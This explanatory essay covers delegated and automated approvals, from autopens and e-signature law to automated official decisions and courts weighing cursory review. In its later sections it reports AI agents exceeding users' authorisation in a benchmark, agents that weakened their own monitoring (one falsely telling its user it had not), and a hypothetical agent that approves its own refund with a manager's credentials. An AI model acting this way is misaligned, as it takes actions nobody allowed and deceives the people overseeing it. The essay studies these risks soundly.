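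But the lawyers stressed that they were not suggesting the president could "delegate the decision to approve and sign a bill". He has to make the decision himself, but someone else may then apply his signature. This is stricter than *Ramsay v Love*, where the decision could be delegated too.

This distinction became a political dispute over Joe Biden's use of an autopen. In June 2025 President Trump ordered an investigation into whether Biden's administration had used the device to sign pardons and other important documents. According to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ quietly closes autopen investigation targeting Biden and aides* (2026), investigators examined whether aides had used it without Biden's full knowledge or authorisation. Biden told the New York Times in July 2025 that he had made every clemency decision himself, though for large groups he had approved the criteria rather than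 each name.

It is unclear whether the criminal inquiry is over. CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cites a source who said prosecutors in Washington had closed it because they never found a legal basis to pursue it. After similar reports in March 2026, the US attorney there, Jeanine Pirro, said she could not comment on "ongoing investigations". Fox 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it's still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026) took this to mean the case was still open, while CNN (2026) reported the case had moved little for months.

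The use of an autopen was always a weak reason to challenge the pardons. The Constitution doesn't mention signing pardons, and even if it required a signature, the reasoning of the 2005 opinion would allow an autopen. A pardon would be far more doubtful if an aide had chosen the recipient and nobody had asked the president, but the signature would look the same. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reports on emails that show Justice Department officials struggling to interpret and correct some of the grants after Biden had announced them. They could have had the same trouble if he had signed every grant by hand, because they needed a clear record of what he had decided.

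### Contracts that nobody reviewed

American electronic commerce laws allow machines to do more than apply a name. The federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law adopted by every state except New York, stop courts from rejecting a signature or contract just because it is electronic. Both define an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record", so a click is enough if the person means it as a signature.

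A person can intend to sign a document without understanding it. Someone who clicks "I agree" beneath forty unread pages, for example, normally intends to sign them. Both laws also count a company as a person, so the intention doesn't have to belong to a particular employee.

Section 14 of UETA lets two parties' electronic agents (programs that act without a person's review) form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) explains. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine". E-SIGN also allows software to form contracts, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

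Proskauer points out that an AI agent's developers and users may want different things. A developer could design a shopping agent to favour a preferred seller, even when the user would get a better deal elsewhere. The agent might also misread a request for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and order 101 packs. The user may then have to pay the seller and try to recover the money from the developer, whose terms of service probably disclaim responsibility.

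Section 14 makes a contract enforceable without a review, but it doesn't satisfy a company's own requirement for one. Suppose a company's rules require a manager to review every purchase above $5,000, and its purchasing agent places a $7,000 order without that review. The seller could enforce the order, but the agent would still have broken the rule, and the company would have to deal with the missing approval.

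An English judge has accepted a name that software added automatically as a valid signature. In 2018, a solicitor named David Tear sent an email confirming that his client would sell a small plot on Lake Windermere and give up a disputed right of way for £175,000. A contract to sell land needs a signature, and Microsoft Outlook had put Tear's name at the bottom of the email under a setting his firm used. The client later tried to get out of the deal. In *Neocleous & Anor v Rees* (2019), Judge Pearce of the County Court at Manchester held that the footer was a signature. Someone had deliberately created the setting, Tear knew about it, and he had typed "Many thanks" just above where his name would appear. The recipient also could not tell whether Tear or the software had added the name.

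The Court of Appeal approved this guidance in 2022, according to Estates Gazette. Lamont was more worried, because a signature is supposed to make people pause before they commit, and an automatic footer can't do that. She thought people might sell land by accident.

Under the ruling, a setting that someone creates once can sign everything that follows. But Outlook only added Tear's name to an email he had written himself, and his client had told him to accept the price. A script that approves refunds would make the decision as well as add the signature, so the ruling is less helpful than it looks to a manager who wants to use one.

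### Signatures that belong to one person

EU law separates people from organisations more strictly. Under the eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and signatures, only a natural person can sign. A company uses an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from the company and that nobody has altered it since.

A basic electronic signature under eIDAS can be almost any data that someone uses to sign. An advanced signature must also identify the signatory, reveal any later change to the document, and use signing data, typically a cryptographic key, that the signatory can keep under their "sole control" with a high level of confidence. A qualified signature needs an approved device and certificate as well, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. For an advanced seal, the organisation must control the key, but no one person needs sole control of it.

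The refund company's system could seal each automated approval in the company's name, so that anybody could check where it came from without being led to think that the manager had signed it. A seal would not satisfy a rule requiring a person's signature. Even when a person does sign, sole control of the signing key does not guarantee that they thought about what they signed, since it only restricts who can use the key.

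The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, cover records that the agency requires, such as a drug maker's batch records. Every electronic signature must be unique to one individual, and the company may not reassign it. The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. If the signature relies on a password or something similar, only its genuine owner may use it, and the company must set up its system so that anyone else would need an accomplice to use it.

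Suppose a quality manager at a drug company gives her password to a colleague, who approves a batch while she is on holiday. In an ordinary contract case, her permission could make the signature hers, but under Part 11, lending the password is part of the breach. The record would also misstate who approved the batch, which could matter a great deal if patients fell ill and investigators needed to find whoever had looked at the test results.

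### Agreeing to something and stating that it is true

Ramsay's guarantee was a case of assent, a signature or click by which a person agrees to be bound. An agent can give assent for someone else because the obligation doesn't depend on what that person has read. In an opinion quoted in *The Signature in Law*, William Wirt, an early US Attorney General, described a signature as "an indication and proof of the parties' assent" and thought that one made with a straw dipped in blood would be as valid as one in ink.

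An attestation is different because it states a fact, and authorising a false statement doesn't make it true. The manager, her deputy or a program can truthfully record that the warehouse has received four returned machines, because that fact doesn't depend on who records it. But "I have read this file", like the lawyer's signature in *Pavelic*, is true only if the signer did the reading.

In August 2010, one of Ramsay's assistants in London used the signature machine to sign a power of attorney and a deed of trust for him, then signed both herself as the witness. The solicitor handling the deal soon telephoned about the power of attorney, because the other party knew that Ramsay was in the United States and the assistant was not. The machine's signature might have committed Ramsay to the documents, but the assistant had not seen him sign them. Ramsay had to sign both again by hand, in front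 of another assistant in America. Lamont notes that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, says the witness to a deed must be physically present even if everyone signs electronically.

A single signature can both commit someone to an agreement and declare that something is true. Someone who signs a loan application may agree to repay the money and also declare that they have read the warnings. A broker with the right authority could sign for them and commit them to the loan, but the declaration would be false if they had never read the warnings.

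An approval doesn't fit neatly into either category. Like assent, it has an effect, since it permits an action that could not otherwise go ahead, and organisations often let one person give permission for another. But if the organisation created the requirement so that someone would look at each case, readers of the log will take an approval to mean that someone did. How long they must look is a separate question, but when a script enters a manager's name without opening the file, neither the script nor the manager has looked at all.

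### The script under the manager's login

Whether the manager gave permission affects some of the consequences of the refund script, but not all of them:

| Who set up the script | Is the signature hers? | Is "I have reviewed this refund" true? | Can the customer rely on the approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | Yes | No | Usually |
| A colleague, with her permission | Yes | No | Usually |
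| A colleague, without telling her | No | No | Possibly |
| The AI agent, using her credentials without permission | No | No | Possibly |

If the manager wrote the script herself, she can't plausibly disown the entries. Like Tear, she knows that the software adds her name, and she intends other people to act on it. It makes little difference if a colleague wrote the script and she agreed to its use, unless a rule like Part 11 forbids her to lend her signature.

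The manager's permission alone doesn't make the approvals comply with the policy. Ramsay could delegate as much authority over his own affairs to Hutcheson as he liked, but the manager's power to approve refunds belongs to the company, and she can delegate it only as far as the company allows. She is more like a president with an autopen. If the policy requires her decision, she has to make it herself, though she may be able to have a machine enter it.

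The log can also mislead people even if the finance manager authorised every entry. "Approved by the finance manager, 14:32" implies that she acted at 14:32, when she may have done nothing at that time. Denning had the same complaint about the assistant who left out "p.p." The log should name the script, just as it would name an AI reviewer acting under her authority, so that an auditor can ask whether the policy permits the arrangement. If the approval screen contains the words "I have reviewed this refund", the script records a false statement each time it runs, and her permission makes matters worse for her because she arranged for those statements to be made.

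If a colleague set up the script without telling her, the approvals are not hers, though she may have trouble proving it. UETA attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side may try to show this with any evidence, including evidence that the login was secure. Her user name is therefore evidence, but not proof, that she approved the refund. *Ramsay v Love* also helps her somewhat. Love argued that even if Hutcheson lacked authority, Ramsay should be bound because he carelessly left the machine in Hutcheson's control. Morgan said he would have rejected this argument because trusting Hutcheson with the machine was not negligent. A manager who reasonably trusted a colleague with access to her account could make a similar argument, although her employer may have stricter rules about passwords. Her argument is much weaker if she discovers the script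 and lets it keep running.

Customers usually can't see how a refund was approved. Someone with a genuine complaint who gets a message confirming a $7,200 refund has little reason to wonder who approved it, and courts often protect people who reasonably rely on what a company appears to have authorised. That protection doesn't cover someone who invented the complaint. If the AI agent took the manager's credentials and approved its own request, the refund would be unapproved under the company's policy, but the company might still have to honour it because it chose to let the agent deal with customers.

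## Whether a rule set in advance can count as approval

The script under the manager's login checked nothing, but somebody had decided what it would approve. Suppose the manager made that decision herself. She spends two days reviewing last year's refund claims, identifies the kinds she has never had a reason to refuse, and writes a rule that approves all future refunds of those kinds. Over the next three months the rule releases about 5,700 refunds, and she reads none of them.

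She has a good case that setting the rule counts as approval. She can test it on old claims before using it to pay anyone, and she can show it to the auditors. Two customers with the same claim will get the same answer, which no one could guarantee when she was clearing 200 requests a day by hand.

The objection is that the company required a person to review refunds above $5,000, presumably because it didn't trust a rule to decide them. If the reviewer replaces her review with a rule, she undoes that choice on her own authority. Her rule also stays the same after she writes it, while dishonest customers can learn which requests it approves.

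Two eight-hour days spread over 5,700 refunds come to about ten seconds each, only twice what she spent when she clicked without reading. Her supporters would call this arithmetic unfair, since nobody judges a doctor's work on a safe dose by dividing the time it took by the number of patients who later receive it. But the doctor still asks each patient about allergies. Whether a rule counts as approval depends largely on whether a case might contain something that whoever wrote the rule would have wanted to know.

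### The £25 rule

English public law calls this danger fettering a discretion. It occurs when an official settles in advance how to make a choice that Parliament meant them to make case by case. Fettering concerns when the decision is made, so it is separate from the Carltona principle, which concerns who may decide for a minister.

The leading case arose under a 1966 Act, which provided that the Board of Trade "may" make grants towards new industrial plant, normally 20 percent of the cost. The British Oxygen Company spent more than £4 million over three years on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, so it might have received some £800,000. But the Board had a rule against paying for any item that cost less than £25.

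The company relied on a 1919 judgment about a port authority. Lord Justice Bankes said there that an authority may adopt a policy, tell the applicant what it is, and follow it after hearing them, unless their case is exceptional, but may not make a rule against hearing a particular kind of application at all.

In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), Lord Reid agreed with this but refused to apply it literally. He saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. A ministry that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have "a policy so precise that it could well be called a rule", and he had no objection as long as the ministry was "willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The ministry did not have to offer an oral hearing. Its officials had carefully considered everything the company submitted, so the House of Lords upheld the £25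 rule.

Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but doubted the reasoning. It seemed to him "somewhat pointless and a waste of time" to consider applications that were bound to fail under the policy, although people could still argue for a different policy. He had a point, because an organisation that offers to hear exceptions but never grants one is following the procedure for discretion without exercising any.

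The case helps the finance manager, but less than it first seems to, because the Board was unusually free to choose its own test. Lord Reid could find nothing in the Act to guide it on who should get a grant. An approver whose instructions list factors to consider is less free to write a rule that ignores those factors.

More importantly, the £25 rule denied the company money, so the company noticed, wrote letters and sued. The manager's rule approves refunds, and people who receive $7,200 have no reason to tell her that their case is unusual, especially if they invented the complaint. Her willingness to consider exceptions does little good if nobody tells her about them, so a rule that approves payments needs its own way of finding them.

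### Legislatures that allow it openly

Some legislatures have specified which official decisions a machine may make. Germany added section 35a to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2017. According to the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "Beurteilungsspielraum", usually translated as a margin of appreciation. Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose what to do. They have a margin of appreciation when the law leaves them to judge whether a condition is met and the courts largely accept their judgment.

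*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) describes one reading of the section that limits it to simple cases that computers can handle easily and courts can fully review. Authorities have barely used it so far. The main examples are vehicle registration and broadcasting fee notices. For the fee notices, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* repeats the ban on discretion. German scholars also count traffic lights as automated administrative decisions, since a red light is a binding order that no official issues at the time.

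Section 35a also lets only the legislature, not an agency, decide which procedures are suitable for automation. Applied to the refund company, this would let whoever wrote the approval policy, but not the manager, replace the manager's review with a rule.

German law then deals with unusual cases. An authority that automates must take account of relevant facts supplied by the person concerned if the automatic process would miss them. For income tax the rules are more specific, and officials take over a return in three situations:

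- a risk management system flags it, using criteria that the tax authority keeps secret
- staff select it in a random check
- the taxpayer asks for a person in a special section of the form.

Only the last of these depends on the taxpayer, so the system can find a return that is wrong in the taxpayer's favour.

If an authority automates a decision without the legal basis it needs, scholars tend to regard the decision as unlawful but still effective, and courts may sometimes disregard the mistake. But if the decision called for discretion, it may be void. The result in *Adams* was harsher, because the order was invalid even if the right person would have made it.

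Austria has gone further. Its administrative procedure law required a human to approve each decision, according to the Austrian Parliament's notes on the reform. On 23 September 2026 the lower house voted to let authorities issue written decisions with no human involvement, using either fixed rules or AI. The minister responsible gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples, according to Cornelißen's *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026). A person who wants an official to review the decision has two weeks to ask, and otherwise the automated decision stands. Januschewsky, in *KI-Bescheide in Österreich* (2026), supports the idea but thinks the law goes too far, because it turns a human in the loop into a "Human on Request". The right to ask also helps only when someone dislikes a decision, so it will not catch subsidies granted by mistake.

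In Australia, section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the minister's control, and treats the minister as having made those decisions. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 does the same for the head of the department. Neither section's wording excludes discretionary decisions. Such provisions matter because an Australian appeal court held in *Pintarich* (2018) that a computer-generated letter about a tax debt was not a decision, since no official had reached one. But they only settle whose decision it is in law, and a minister can be treated as having decided a visa application without having considered it.

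Bavaria is also challenging the German restriction on automating discretionary decisions. Its parliament has passed a law that in principle allows AI to make such decisions in any administrative procedure, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. The minister Florian Herrmann suggested starting with grants, public contracts, market permits and simple building permits, and argued that human officials also make decisions that fail in court. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a blank cheque and wanted people to decide wherever a case needs experience and tact. A manager who writes a rule for her own inbox does so without the public debate that Bavaria's legislators held before they voted.

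### What a rule can settle beforehand

The £25 limit shows what legislators mean by a fixed criterion. Judgment was needed only to choose the number, not to decide each application. A clerk in 1967 and a program today would get the same answer for the same cylinder, and anyone with the invoice could check it.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer use the phrase "prevailing public interest" to show that the legal definition of discretion doesn't quite capture the problem. Courts can fully review how an official applied the phrase, so legally the official has no discretion, but someone still has to weigh the interests in each case. A better test is whether two careful people with the same file and rule could reasonably disagree about what the rule requires. If they couldn't, whoever wrote the rule has already made the decision; otherwise, whoever applies the rule makes part of it.

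This matters a great deal when a language model applies the rule. Suppose the manager's instruction is to approve refunds where the complaint seems genuine. A model can follow it, probably quite well, but the model, rather than the manager, decides whether each complaint is genuine. She has therefore delegated the review to an AI, and she would have to defend that delegation with evidence of how often the AI is right.

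Fixed criteria have drawbacks. The Board's rule excluded £4 million worth of cylinders but would have accepted a single item costing £26. Fixed criteria also depend on facts that someone has to establish. "The warehouse has confirmed the return" is a clear condition, but its reliability depends on how well the person who opens the box checks it.

In a case between these two, an official has discretion and uses it to write guidelines for every later case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this a borderline case for automation in Germany. Automation may also be lawful if the circumstances leave only one permissible answer. The manager is in a similar position to the official if the policy lets her decide how to review refunds, because she can argue that she used her judgment when she wrote the rule. That argument is weaker if the policy requires her to approve "each" refund.

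### How broad the rules become

Software developers already write standing rules for AI agents. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of Claude Code's active command-line users had written one for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5 percent of users allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives, including code that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. If these are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with hardly any limits. If they are percentages of the users who wrote rules, slightly under half did.

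Presumably, few of these people meant to approve everything. A developer who has answered the same question about Python thirty times writes a rule to stop the question, and the rule names the tool because that is what the prompt displayed. But the risk depends on what the command does, which the rule doesn't specify. The finance manager would make the same mistake if she approved every refund submitted on a particular form.

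The figures cover what users permitted but not what their agents then did. Some users may work in isolated environments where a broad rule does little harm. Users were also mostly giving away control over their own work, as Ramsay did, and that is more theirs to give away than control over a company's money. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

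Others wrote no rules but still stopped answering prompts. About 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Clicking "don't ask again" technically approves thousands of future commands, but it is hard to call that a considered decision about any of them.

### Agents that stretch a permission

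Even a carefully worded permission can fail if the agent takes it to cover more than its author meant. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this happens. The researchers collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions and built 286 tasks from them. For each task, they recorded what the user had asked for, what would count as finishing, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one example, a user asks for a list of emails she might delete, and the agent deletes some promotional emails. This exceeds her request even though she loses nothing.

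They gave each task to four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three different harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of them. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across configurations, and more reasoning made almost no difference. Agents also overstepped in 19.1 percent of the runs that completed the task, so the overstepping was not simply a result of failing at the work.

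Zhang and colleagues compared 87 matched pairs of tasks, in which either an attacker's planted text or an ordinary pressure of the job pushed the agent towards overstepping. Agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6 percent under attack. Malicious instructions were therefore not the main cause, and protecting against hackers would leave much of the problem in place.

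Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and put temptation into each, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed beforehand, and an agent may have taken others. OpenAI's own test shows how much the rate depends on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate in the university study, but it went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time when OpenAI gave it difficult or impossible problems without the safeguards it has in normal use. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did so in that test, so this weakness may well be shrinking.

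Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. It doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because a cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less. But a broad standing rule mostly serves to stop the agent from asking, and it would be unwise to assume that this does no harm.

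In October 2026 OpenAI said that two of its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them while doing routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both agents had considered whether to leave the safeguards alone, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One relied on an instruction from an earlier, different task. The other falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

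Nobody at OpenAI had written a rule allowing this. The agents read permission into instructions about something else, which can happen whenever a rule exists only as words for the agent to interpret. This is much harder when separate software enforces the limit. If the payment system rejects everything above $8,000 and the agent can't change that system, the limit holds however the agent interprets its instructions. Monitoring needs the same protection, so no standing rule for routine work should let the agent change it.

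### Two rules for large refunds

The finance manager could write a rule like this, and have the payment system enforce it:

> Until 31 March, approve a refund of between $5,000 and $8,000 if the warehouse has scanned every machine and recorded it as undamaged, the amount is no more than the customer paid for those machines, and the money returns to the account that paid. Approve one refund per account, and stop for the day at $600,000. Send the finance manager all other requests, any request that a customer or colleague has questioned, and one in ten of those that qualify, chosen at random before payment.

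Each condition has a definite answer, so no one has to interpret the rule when a request comes in. The request from the customer who claimed $7,200 for four machines but sent back three would fail the second condition and go to the manager. The rule defines the AI system's authority in advance and requires human review at clear thresholds, as Artzt and deVadoss recommend in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*.

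If half of the day's 200 requests qualify, the rule approves 90 and she reviews the other 110, with 4.4 minutes for each instead of 2.4. Those 110 include 10 qualifying requests chosen at random, so that she can look for cases that nobody will complain about. Suppose one qualifying refund in 100 is fraudulent in a way she would recognise. Reviewing ten a day, she has about a 40 percent chance of seeing one in the first working week and an 88 percent chance in the first month. By the end of that month, the company would have paid about 19 fraudulent claims under the rule, or some $113,000 at an average of $6,000 each. The company should compare that loss with what she missed when she approved everything by hand. Because the rule expires, someone has to make that comparison before renewing it.

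This could count as approval, because she can explain why the rule released any given refund, and she chose that reason. But because the policy uses the word "each", the finance director should adopt the rule as company policy rather than leave her to issue it.

The second rule is much shorter:

> Approve any refund that the agent has checked and considers justified.

The rule has no limit on the amount and no end date, and it never refers a request to a person. She has formed a view about the agent but not about the refunds. The agent that requests the money also determines whether the request passes, so there is no separation of duties. If an auditor asks in June why $19,000 went out on 9 February, she can only answer that the agent requested it. The company might have good reason to let the agent decide if tests showed that it rarely made mistakes. But since no one is approving those refunds,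 the company should then drop the approval requirement for them.

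## How much attention makes an approval a decision

A manager who answers all 200 refund requests without reading them contributes little that a script would not, even though approving each refund herself seems safer than writing rules. In disputes over a tax letter and debt collection, courts have had to decide how much thought a decision needs, and lawmakers are now trying to define in data protection law when a person was really involved.

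### The letter that nobody read

In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent Joseph Pintarich a bill for about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request, Mr Celantano, discussed it with both men and then typed a few details into a computer template. The system sent Pintarich a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, which said the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich had asked for the terms in writing so that he could borrow the money. His bank relied on the letter to make the loan, and he paid on time.

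Celantano had never read the letter. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He also wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval to cancel more than $75,000. The office later refused to cancel most of the interest. Pintarich argued that the letter had already settled the matter.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against the taxpayer by two judges to one. The majority agreed with him that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward sign of that conclusion, and nobody had reached the conclusion stated in the letter.

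Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision, and would have answered yes to both. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, gets back with a mistake in it, and signs without checking. He also expected the majority's test to become outdated quickly, because complex decisions made without human thought were "rapidly becoming unexceptional".

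An earlier Australian case shows that people can decide something without thinking about it. Two organisations had asked a local council for permission to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. When the council approved one, a court held that it had also refused the other, even if nobody had considered the refusal. The majority in *Pintarich* accepted this but thought the earlier case raised a different problem, which was whether the unsuccessful organisation could seek a review.

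The majority's rule left Pintarich liable for most of the roughly $318,000 that the letter had appeared to save him. Kerr pointed out that the bank might also have lent money it would otherwise have kept. Pintarich tried to argue on appeal that the letter was a binding contract, or that the office could not go back on what it had told him, but the judges said he should have raised these points at the trial. A taxpayer who raises them in time may do better. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reports that the High Court, Australia's highest, refused to hear a further appeal. A senior tax official then assured senators that the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

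The majority admitted that the result might look unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted this, given how many departments were automating their work. The rule also gives organisations an incentive to be careless. The tax office got out of honouring its letter by proving that its own officer hadn't read it, and carelessness shouldn't release an organisation from its promises.

Kerr's approach is fairer to outsiders, who can only see the letter. The majority's question is more useful inside the organisation, because an auditor can't tell from a message to the customer whether the finance manager decided to pay a refund.

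Under *Pintarich*, a careless click may still count as a decision. Celantano never intended to cancel the interest, but a manager who clicks "Approve" on a $7,200 refund does intend to approve it, even if she knows nothing about it. That intention may be all the mental process the majority required. The trial judge had gone further and required some "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis". American judges have looked more closely at how much of this a person has to do.

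### A lawyer's name on a million letters

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a US federal law, forbids debt collectors from misleading people, including by falsely implying that a message comes from a lawyer. To apply this rule, judges have to decide what a lawyer's name on a message implies to the reader about the lawyer's part in the case.

The leading case, *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), concerned a $9.42 debt to a magazine publisher. The publisher's debt collector sent about a million letters a year on its behalf, using a lawyer's letterhead and a copy of his signature. According to Judge Kevin McNulty's summary in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), the lawyer had approved the wording of the letters and the computer procedure that produced them, but did not look at any debtor's file or decide who should get a letter. An appeal court held that, unless the letter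 indicates otherwise, a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about the individual case. The court expected that "few, if any" mass-produced letters with a copied signature would comply with the law, according to JD Supra's *Law Firm-Issued Collections Letters Continue to Pose High Risks*.

The lawyer in *Clomon* had used his judgment on the method, roughly as a manager does when she writes a standing rule, and the court did not say the method was bad. The letters were misleading because they implied to each debtor that the lawyer had also used his judgment on that debtor's case.

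A lawyer's brief look at the files was not enough in *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002). His firm checked a creditor's data for gaps and errors, reported which debtors it would write to, and waited at least 24 hours so the creditor could correct mistakes. He looked over nearly all the printouts himself, for perhaps a few seconds each. The court accepted that he had taken some steps but called them a "veneer" of compliance. He had checked the data for errors without forming a professional opinion on whether any of the debtors owed the money.

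A firm can avoid the false impression by stating that no lawyer was involved, but the disclaimer has to be believable. One firm printed its disclaimer on the back of a letter whose front implied that a lawyer was involved, and an appeal court disregarded the disclaimer. McNulty compared such letters to Magritte's painting of a pipe with the caption "This is not a pipe".

### Four seconds for a lawsuit

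A company called Midland bought Daniel Bock's credit card debt. Midland's law firm, Pressler and Pressler, prepared a lawsuit against him for $8,124.55 with almost no work by lawyers. Software checked whether Bock was dead, bankrupt or without a usable address. Non-lawyer staff checked the deadline for suing and other details, and then a team filled in a standard complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

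The complaint then went into an electronic queue for Ralph Gulko, the only lawyer who approved such cases for New Jersey. One of his screens showed the draft, and the other showed a summary of the data with any warnings from the earlier checks. If he saw no problem, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his signature. He usually reviewed 300 to 400 complaints a day, and sometimes as many as 1,000. On 20 October 2011 he reviewed 673 and rejected ten. The computer's records show that Bock's file was open for four seconds.

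McNulty had no objection to the automation. He wrote that the law "does not mandate drudgery or enshrine outmoded business methods". He also accepted that reasonable people could disagree about how much review a lawyer owes, but he thought a four-second scan fell short on any view. Under his test, a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has done two things by the time of signing:

1. drafted the complaint or carefully reviewed it
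2. made an inquiry, reasonable in the circumstances, that is enough to support a good-faith belief that the facts and the law support the claim.

Gulko had done neither. Nobody at the firm had read Bock's card agreement or the document that supposedly transferred the debt to Midland, and its software had not checked them either. Yet the complaint's first claim was that Midland now owned the debt, and the same sentence mistakenly called the bank a defendant. The error probably came from the firm's template, so anyone who carefully read a single complaint had a chance to notice it.

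Pressler argued that the complaint's allegations were not false. McNulty replied that this did not matter, because the false statement was the implication that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. Bock could therefore win even though he had settled the original lawsuit by agreeing to pay $3,000.

The law firm appealed, but the appeal court never ruled on the four seconds. The US Supreme Court had just decided in another case that people can't sue in federal court over a breach of a statute unless it caused them a concrete injury. Rendell (2016), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, sent the case back for McNulty to consider whether Bock had suffered one. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that misleading a debtor about a lawyer's involvement is a concrete injury, and restored the judgment for Bock. The damages were $1,000, the most the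 law allows without proof of actual loss. The US Supreme Court tightened its rule on concrete injury in 2021, so a federal court might dismiss the same claim today.

### When designing the process was enough

Another federal judge was more generous to a firm that sent far more letters. Between July 2011 and October 2017, the law firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis sent 4.2 million demand letters, or more than 1,800 a day including weekends. No lawyer had to look at an individual account before a letter went out. The federal consumer finance regulator sued, claiming that the words "Attorneys at Law" at the top of the letters misled people.

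In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled against the regulator. The firm's lawyers had vetted the clients, written the debt-collection letters and set the criteria by which software removed unsuitable accounts. They had also drawn up and enforced hundreds of policies and procedures. An advisory jury found that the letters were misleading but that lawyers had been meaningfully involved in collecting the debts. The judge agreed only with the second finding, and held that it defeated the regulator's whole case.

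In a survey for the regulator, 40 percent of people who saw the letter believed that a lawyer had reviewed the account, compared with 20 percent for a version that replaced "attorneys at law" with "collection services". The judge did not find the survey's author credible, and the questions never defined "review". But if the figures are roughly right, many readers took the firm's name to mean that a lawyer had looked at their case.

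The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Clomon*, though the facts differed. Weltman's letters carried the firm's name rather than a lawyer's signature. The firm also required a lawyer to review the account before anyone could file a lawsuit, the stage at which Gulko had spent four seconds. The two cases are compatible if designing a process makes a person responsible for the process, while signing a document implies attention to that document.

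The finance manager's approval is closer to Gulko's signature. Her name appears beside a single refund, and her company's policy requires her to approve "each" refund. If she had designed an excellent filter for suspicious claims, she could truthfully say so, but she still would not have reviewed the $7,200 refund.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

The same question arises for doctors who approve an insurer's refusals to pay. In 2023 ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about two and a half years of full-time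 work.

Cigna has said that the process was meant to pay doctors faster for common, fairly inexpensive procedures, and that it applied only after patients had been treated. Wrongly rejecting such a claim leaves the patient with a bill, which is less serious than withholding treatment. A simple mismatch between a test and a diagnosis may also need little thought. But if the doctors didn't open the files, it is hard to see what medical judgment they added to the software's result.

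No court has yet decided whether this was a proper review. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and the judge rejected some of their legal claims but let them amend the rest (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) lists six named plaintiffs, who alleged that Cigna had denied insurance claims "without meaningful medical review". Another plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

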